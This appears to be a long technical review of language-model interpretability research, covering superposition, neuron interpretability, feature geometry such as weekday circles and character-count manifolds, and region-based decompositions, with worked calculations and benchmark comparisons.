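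Suppose the first axis is size, the second is furriness, and the direction for "cat" is (−0.6, 0.8). When the model processes a cat, the activation is (−0.6, 0.8). The projections are 1 for cat, −0.6 for size and 0.8 for furriness, and all three are correct. The cat direction alone accounts for the whole activation, and so do size and furriness together, so adding all three contributions gives (−1.2, 1.6), twice the activation.

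Halving every coefficient would make the sum correct, but the coefficient for cat would then be 0.5, while the circuit that looks up facts about cats reads 1. If an analyst lists only animals, the fact lookups are easy to follow, but a circuit that reads size appears to have a thousand small connections. Listing only attributes makes the size circuit simple but gives each animal circuit fifty connections. A sparse autoencoder would tend to learn the animals, because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active animal than for fifty active attributes.

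One objection to the example is that the animals are not features, only sets of attributes that often occur together. In this model an elephant has no identity apart from its attributes, so the model cannot combine "elephant" freely with "tiny", "furry" and "pink". Bushnaq accepts this limit but replies that a circuit can still read the elephant direction, or the sum of the elephant and tiny directions, with interference of around 1/√50, or 0.14. An explanation of the model that leaves out the elephant direction will miss how those circuits work, whether or not one calls that direction a feature.

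The argument shows that such cases are possible, and Bushnaq only guesses that they are common. If they are, individual projections remain useful because each circuit reads one, but attempts to split an activation into a single complete list of parts fail. Bushnaq suggests instead first separating the computations in the network's weights, then checking which directions each one reads.

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, questions whether adding vectors adds their effects. Hewitt trained one vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Two other vectors each steered towards one task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third. A critic could object that gradient descent will find unnatural vectors if the training objective rewards them, and these vectors do show what is possible rather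 than what is typical. Hewitt answers that there is no better reason to consider mean differences natural, and that they usually steer less well. The result is a reason to check whether a projection of 4 means more of the same thing as a projection of 2.

### Did researchers misread the classic evidence?

The case for dictionaries also rested on *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, from the image network InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition offered an explanation, in which a network with more features than neurons represents unrelated features with the same neuron, since they rarely occur together.

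*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition and polysemanticity are separate ideas. Rotating a code with one neuron per feature makes the neurons polysemantic without adding any features, so polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic examples. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of that evidence. In one famous circuit, a car feature spreads into a set of dog neurons, as if the network were storing the car in a combination for later neurons to decode. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

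Cammarata attributes the hard-to-interpret last layer of InceptionV1 to its architecture and to weak tools. After standard improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. Under superposition, we would expect smaller networks to pack more unrelated things into each neuron.

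The essay estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model, that about 90% of neuron *poles* have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so each neuron has a positive and a negative pole. Much of what looks like a mixture comes from a pattern that Cammarata calls *recursive generalization*. One neuron at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final list of examples might think the neuron mixed unrelated things.

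Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count. He presents the essay's claim as a working hypothesis, and it appears to conflict with the ROTATE experiments on neuron weights, which found many separately testable concepts in each neuron. Different counting rules could explain part of the conflict, because ROTATE would list "diy" and "do it yourself" as two channels, while Cammarata would see one job with an offshoot.

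### How sparse and predictable neurons are

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported measurements that support the essay in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which splits each MLP into many small ones (experts) and uses a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero at every token raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that accounted for nearly all of their effect on the output.

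They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to tell passages on which the neuron fires from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- Activations simulated from the description undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be undone, where the neuron was strongly active.
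- Text written from the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is easy to pass. A description such as "Colorado" will separate passages about Colorado from random ones even if the neuron responds to western American states in general. Separating them from passages about Utah and Wyoming would be harder. The simulation test is more demanding because it requires predicting the right activation at each token, but it covers only strong activations.

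Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested whether a neuron's strongest activations are enough to explain it. They removed neurons one at a time from the image network ResNet-50 and measured the effect on every image in a test set. The 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, the top 10% for 31%, and the top half for 77%. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so a label based only on the images that activated it most would have missed the animals.

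These figures do not directly contradict Goodfire's. Oikarinen and Weng added up the size of every change, helpful or harmful, while small helpful and harmful changes can cancel out in Goodfire's total loss. The networks also differ greatly. Still, an analyst who labels a neuron from its top examples should treat the label as a claim about high activations only. Oikarinen and Weng proposed describing a neuron by a weighted sum of concepts, fitted to its whole range of activations.

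Goodfire's sparsity result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended it to 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each must keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number kept per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 across all layers. The number also rose with size in the three other families that don't use mixture-of-experts layers, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.

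Goodfire's own model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if one ranks all of them together. Both figures include one always-active expert that Goodfire left untouched. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons seemed selective largely because the router, which assigns tokens to experts, had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai had not yet run that check on Goodfire's model.

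These results show that a complete account of one prediction would be very long. Despite the title, the neurons aren't necessarily hard to interpret, because a model could use 286,000 of them per token with a clear meaning for each. Sparse autoencoders might not shorten that account. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as autoencoders provide, and used them to trace which parts of a model cause its answers.

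### What a neuron adds

A neuron that fires on unrelated inputs may still do the same thing each time, because an MLP neuron multiplies its activation by one fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore studied what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the name "John". The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, and an automated description of when it fires doesn't mention the name.

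Shone and Dunlap read the added vectors with the *J-lens*, a method for identifying concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens measures how small changes at one layer affect later activity and averages these effects over many positions in many texts. This gives a single linear map for each layer, so each score is a projection. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions contribute very noisy values to the average, and that fitting separate maps to clusters of activations gives more reliable readings.

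Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This low rate is evidence against superposition in the neurons' outputs, which should make such cases common. The vector a neuron adds is fixed, so a neuron that stored "cat" and "car" together in its output would add both whenever it fired, even if the input contained only a cat. However, the J-lens detects concepts that the model could express in words, so it could miss a second contribution that has no verbal form.

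They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. An analyst can therefore use it as a candidate direction in more than one layer, without labels or training.

Facts remained spread out, so making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of them represented related concepts. An analyst looking for where a model stores the author of a Gospel should therefore expect several directions with related meanings, such as one for "John" and another for the Bible.

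### Clean neurons and a crowded residual stream

Even if every neuron represented exactly one feature, the residual stream could still be in superposition. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million MLP neurons, and all of them add their outputs to a stream with 5,376 dimensions. At most 5,376 of those output vectors can be linearly independent.

In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) proposes this division, with compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that the residual stream needs compression much more, that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. A further argument is that a method for splitting a network's weights into components found fewer active MLP components than neurons. These arguments give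 reasons to expect the pattern but do not measure it directly.

The 286,000 neurons that the Gemma model needs per token amount to about 4,600 in each of its 62 layers. If one layer's neurons all added unrelated vectors of equal strength, the interference formula would put the noise on any one of them at √(4,600/5,376), or about 0.93, nearly as large as the signal. The real noise will differ, because some neurons are much stronger than others and neurons with related jobs may add similar vectors. Still, it makes sense to read a neuron's activation directly, where possible, instead of projecting the residual stream onto the neuron's output vector. The activation gives exactly what the neuron contributed, without the overlapping vectors that the projection also picks up.

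### Neurons as detectors

In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether single neurons can detect harmful text. They chose the neurons without labelled examples, using the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions and J-lens readings. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' output vectors steered the models about as well as trained methods did.

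The lower detection scores would be expected if harmfulness is spread over many neurons. A trained probe can add up evidence from all of them and subtract whatever they share with harmless text, while a single neuron uses only one coordinate. The probe remains the better detector for an analyst who has labels. Neurons are more useful when the analyst has no labels or doesn't know what to look for. For example, they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models, where a probe would have needed examples of the behaviour first.

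All of these results depend on which texts the researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (November 2026), a LessWrong post by testingthewaters, objects that interpretability matters most for unfamiliar situations, but Goodfire's descriptions might mainly capture how neurons behave on familiar text. The post lists kinds of text still to test, including patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, glitch tokens, system prompts and attempts to bypass safeguards. It also proposes judging an explanation by whether it lets people predict the model's behaviour better than they could by reading the prompt.

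The objection identifies a gap in the evidence but doesn't show that the descriptions fail there. It also applies to probes and autoencoders, but it is especially important for the interference calculation. Unusual text may activate combinations of features that rarely occurred together in training, and training put the least pressure on the network to keep the directions of those features apart. A threshold that gives few false positives on ordinary web pages could give many on jailbreak prompts, so it needs testing on them before anyone relies on it there.

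## When a variable lies on a curve or in separate regions

Suppose a layer places the seven weekdays evenly around a circle of radius 1, so that neighbouring days are 51 degrees apart. Projected onto Monday's direction, Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday −0.22, and Thursday and Friday −0.90. No link function applied to this index can separate Tuesday from Sunday.

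Turning the direction 13 degrees towards Tuesday gives each day a different score, but in the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. The closest two scores are 0.19 apart, compared with 0.87 between neighbouring days on the circle, so a little noise would make those two days hard to tell apart. If the variable is continuous, like the time of the week, no single direction can identify it, because every score between −1 and 1 belongs to two times. Two projections are then needed, and together they give the angle.

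Ordinary probes can easily miss such a circle. A probe for "is it Monday?" works perfectly, because only Monday scores above 0.62 on the Monday direction. Seven such probes would look like seven separate features, even though their directions all lie in one plane.

### Circular features in language models

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for features like this in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. To distinguish a true two-dimensional feature from two one-dimensional features side by side, they call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent, while in a layer with one direction per dog breed, those directions would never be active together. The weekday circle is irreducible because, whichever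 axes one chooses, knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values, and both coordinates are usually active.

Real features rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close a feature comes to meeting each one. They also acknowledge that the definition is purely statistical. A network could process latitude and longitude jointly even if the two were independent in its data.

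To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped sparse autoencoder directions by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the result. The weekdays and months formed circles in calendar order in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. In GPT-2, the groups for weekdays, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 on a combined score for irreducibility. Few of the other high-scoring groups were interpretable. The researchers could not tell whether interpretable features of this kind are rare, whether they have more than two dimensions, or whether the method missed them.

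They then tested whether models use the circles to answer prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B got 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions right, and Mistral got 31 and 125. GPT-2 got 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, so a model can have the circles without being able to use them for this arithmetic.

For the two larger models, the intervention had three steps:

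1. Reduce the activations on the day's token to five principal components, and fit a linear map from these to the day's position on a circle.
2. Replace the activation's position on the circle with that of another day.
3. Set everything outside this plane to its average, so that the model cannot get the original day from elsewhere.

In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. Engels and colleagues also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, and concluded from Mistral's answers that the model uses the angle to determine the day. Activations for phrases such as "very late on Monday" fell between Monday and Tuesday, although the model only had to answer with whole days.

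The fitted map would be weak evidence without the intervention. With five components and only seven class averages, a linear fit would explain about five sixths of the variance even if the components had nothing to do with the circle, so fitting the days in a scrambled order is a useful baseline. The circle also appeared in plots made without labels, and the plane from the autoencoder also worked in interventions, which is better evidence. In Mistral's layer 8, this plane had a slightly smaller effect than the fitted one (2.01 against 2.58, measured as the change in the model's preference between the two answers). When both layer-8 planes were used at layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still had an effect of 2.32, while the fitted one had almost none.

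### One variable, dozens of dimensions

A circle needs only one more dimension than the variable it encodes, but other curves need far more. For example, a large population of neurons might respond to an angle, with their preferred angles spread evenly around the circle. Each neuron's response falls off on either side of its preferred angle as a Gaussian curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees.

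Two angles 0.4 radians apart excite almost entirely different neurons, and the cosine between their activity vectors is only exp(−0.4²/0.04) = 0.02. About 15 angles fit around the circle at this spacing, so representing them takes at least 15 nearly perpendicular directions.

By symmetry, the covariance of two neurons depends only on the distance between their preferred angles, so the principal components are sine and cosine waves around the circle. A wave with p cycles has a variance proportional to exp(−σ²p²), where σ is the tuning width in radians. With σ = 0.1, it takes 28 components to explain 95% of the variance, even though the neurons encode a single variable. Halving the width doubles the number of components.

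A plot of the first two components looks like a perfect circle, but these components account for only 12% of the variance. Two angles 0.1 radians apart are 20 times closer in this plot than in the full activity, so keeping only these components would lose most of the population's ability to distinguish similar angles. The number of components might also lead someone to conclude that the population encodes 28 variables.

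De and Chaudhuri (2023) proved in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds* that the number of components needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. If the neurons above responded to combinations of two angles, capturing 95% of the variance would take about 940 components, and with three angles about 32,000. Their own example, with eight variables and broad tuning, needs more than 600,000. They assumed noiseless responses and unlimited data, so longer recordings would not reduce these numbers. A similar result holds for neurons whose response is a product, such as a response to an image multiplied by the level of attention, even if they are not selective.

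This is a problem for principal component analysis but not for every projection. The sine and cosine of the angle are weighted sums of the neurons' responses, so an analyst with labels can recover the angle from two projections. Without labels, the analyst wouldn't know that two projections are enough.

De and Chaudhuri suggest that principal components have been so useful in neuroscience because simple laboratory tasks limit how much the activity can vary, and because some brain regions may use flatter codes. In *Scaling Properties of Dimensionality Reduction for Neural Populations and Network Models*, Williamson, Cowley and colleagues (2016) studied the visual cortex of anaesthetised macaques. The number of shared dimensions kept rising as they added neurons and trials, but one dimension accounted for over 60% of the shared variability. The animals saw only a blank grey screen, so these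 recordings do not show how the number of shared dimensions depends on what an animal sees.

### A curve that a linear probe can read

A language model that writes text with a fixed line width must track how many characters are on the current line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. A linear probe after the first layer predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, which would usually be strong evidence for a single direction.

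But the average activations for each character count from 1 to 150 lay on a twisting curve, and it took six components to capture 95% of their variance. The probe works because the projection onto one direction rises steadily along the curve, but it ignores the other bends. This matters for the task because, if the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, an R² of 0.985 would still leave a typical error of about 5 characters, enough to misjudge whether a short word fits.

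Gurnee and colleagues checked that the model uses the six-dimensional space. Deleting it worsened predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. Replacing the activation's position in this space with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

They give two reasons for the curve. First, it improves resolution. On a straight line, 150 distinguishable counts would need activations of very different lengths, which transformers handle badly because they rescale activations. A curve can keep the counts apart while keeping the lengths similar. Second, a curve makes comparison easier. An attention head compares vectors by their dot product. If the count and the line width were each a position on a line, the dot product would just multiply the two numbers, and the result does not peak when they match. With curves, the head can rotate one onto the other so that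 the dot product is largest when the count is slightly below the width. Several heads do this with different offsets, since one head alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) also reports that the mean of a model's predicted distribution was readable locally even though the representation was substantially curved. Linear decoding can therefore succeed whether a variable lies on a straight line, a circle or a much more complicated curve.

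The difference matters for steering. On the weekday circle, a straight path from Monday to Thursday passes the centre at 0.22 of the radius, where a small disturbance can change the angle a lot. A path along the circle goes through Tuesday and Wednesday instead. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits one smooth curve through the average activations for each class in Llama 3.1 8B and another through the model's output probabilities for the same classes. Distances along the two curves approximately matched, so equal steps along the activation curve should produce roughly equal changes in the output.

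Sparse autoencoders can also break a curve into pieces. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe two ways an autoencoder can represent a curve. It can *capture* the curve by using the same few directions for every point, or *tile* it with directions that each cover a short stretch. For the weekdays, tiling might give one direction for Monday and Tuesday and another for Wednesday. In practice, they found a mixture of the two with many redundant directions, which they call *dilution*. They suggest this helps explain why steering with a single feature often fails, since it pushes the activation off the curve. They also found that similar directions are not always enough to identify a group of features, which is a problem for the grouping method that Engels and colleagues used. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues instead look for features that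 tend to be active together or to exclude one another.

### Curves that the analysis creates

A curve in a plot doesn't always have a special role. For example, a random walk in thousands of dimensions, where each step goes in a new random direction, traces roughly a parabola when plotted on its first two principal components. If t runs from 0 to 1 along the walk, these components are close to cos(πt) and cos(2πt), up to scale, and cos(2πt) = 2cos²(πt) − 1. They contain about 61% and 15% of the variance. The plot turns around halfway through the walk, but no event in the walk causes the turn.

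Statisticians have known about similar patterns for decades. *Distance Correlation Methods for Discovering Associations in Large Astrophysical Databases* (2013) traces the name "horseshoe effect" to a 1970 paper by Kendall. In neuroscience, Maxwell Shinn described *phantom oscillations* in 2023. Dyer and Kording (2023) explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* that principal component analysis of signals that are smooth in time or space returns waves even if the signals don't oscillate.

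The same mathematics applies to words. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months occur near each other in text depends mainly on the time between them. They prove that simple word embeddings trained on such data arrange the months in a circle. Historical years, which don't repeat in a cycle, form an open curve with ripples. The predictions matched both the activations of large language models and word embeddings trained on Wikipedia.

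The months still formed a circle when Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics. Other words still indicate the season, since "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August". The circle is therefore a real property of the representation, but word statistics are enough to produce it, so it doesn't show that the model calculates with angles. Only interventions like those on the weekdays can test that.

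*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) explains that in phantom oscillations, each component typically has its own frequency, and the slower waves explain more variance. The paper studies a network trained on nuclear physics and argues that its own plots also show real structure, including a split between even and odd numbers of protons. A good baseline for any curved plot is simulated data with the same smooth similarity between neighbours and no other structure.

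*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) points out that a neat curve through class averages does not show that individual tokens lie near it. If half the Tuesday tokens are in one cluster and half in another, their average may lie where there are no tokens. A plot of class averages should therefore also include individual activations.

*Beyond Explained Variance* (2026) warns that a plot of two components can misrepresent a curved structure even when they explain 95% of the variance. For example, a coil spring with two turns and a height of 0.8 times its radius looks like a circle from above. This view contains about 95% of the variance, but it places points from different turns on top of each other.

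### Three signs of curvature

With these cautions, an analyst can look for three signs that a single direction is not enough.

**The projection folds.** A plot of the projection against the variable shows the fold. On the weekday circle, the projection onto Monday's direction falls from Monday to Thursday and then rises again, so two days can have the same projection. A single-index model gives one prediction for each projection, so it can fit a U-shaped link but can't distinguish those two days.

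**The residual depends on the projection.** An analyst can subtract the projection from each activation and plot the remainder against the projection. If the points lie on a half-circle, the average remainder forms an arch. On a full circle, the two halves cancel and the average is zero everywhere, so the analyst must also check the spread. On a unit circle, the remainder is 1 or −1 when the projection is 0, and 0 when the projection is 1 or −1, so the spread shrinks at extreme projections. Variation in the length of activations can also make the spread depend on the projection, but it usually makes the spread larger at the extremes.

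**The direction changes from one region to another.** The step from Monday to Tuesday and the step from Friday to Saturday both mean "one day later", but the cosine between them is −0.90. Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday step to Friday's position gives a point within 11 degrees of Thursday's direction, so steering with that step moves the day backwards. Noise can also make two estimated directions differ, so the analyst should first check how well two estimates from the same region agree.

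### Regions with their own directions

If directions change from place to place, one solution is to divide the space into regions and fit separate directions in each. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) do this with a *mixture of factor analysers*, a statistical model from the 1990s. It describes an activation in region k as

x = μ_k + W_k z + ε,

where μ_k is the centre of the region, the columns of W_k are its local directions, z holds the position along them, and ε is noise that is independent in each coordinate. Each region is a Gaussian cloud that is wide along a few directions and narrow along the rest. Training adjusts all the regions together to make the observed activations as probable as possible. The model then calculates how probable each region is for a given activation, and finds its local coordinates there.

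Seven equal regions would work well for a continuous weekday circle. Each covers an arc of 51 degrees, and a single local direction along the arc explains almost 99% of the variation within it. This direction turns by 51 degrees from one region to the next.

Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures with 1,000 to 32,000 regions, each with ten local directions, on 100 million activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", where local directions separated sports leagues from government committees. Others covered broad themes such as film genres. An individual direction (a column of W_k) may have no meaning of its own, as in a multi-index model.

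Concepts often spanned several regions. Of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three. So a region, like a direction, is not guaranteed to match a whole concept.

To compare methods, Shafran and colleagues used a benchmark that changes the part of an activation a method has selected and checks whether the model's answer changes as it should. Three of the variables are facts about an entity, such as its continent. The fourth is the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The scores are accuracies in percent:

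| Model and variable | Principal components | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture | Supervised mask | Distributed alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, option position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
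| Llama, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, option position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixture beat the sparse autoencoder in all eight cases and principal components in seven. Distributed alignment search, which uses labels to learn its directions, was best in six of the eight. The mixture's result also depended partly on labels, which were used to train a mask that selected which of its centres and directions to use. Shafran and colleagues trained these mixtures on the benchmark's training examples, which may have given them an advantage over autoencoders trained on general text.

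In a further test on Gemma that used only the centres, without the local directions, accuracy on the three facts hardly changed, but accuracy on the option's position fell from 80% to 39%. Apparently the region an activation falls in is enough to identify a continent, while the option's position depends on variation within regions.

For steering, they moved activations partway towards a region's centre instead of adding a direction. The median score was about twice that of sparse autoencoders in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, although one Llama layer was an exception. Prompting and ReFT-r1, the trained direction that also did well on AxBench, scored higher still.

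The steering comparison has two weaknesses. First, each mixture steered towards the concepts of its own regions and each autoencoder towards those of its own features, so one method may have had easier targets. Second, moving an activation towards a fixed centre erases part of what it contained, and the test could hardly detect that loss because the prompt, "I think that", contained little to preserve and the score measured only the concept and fluency.
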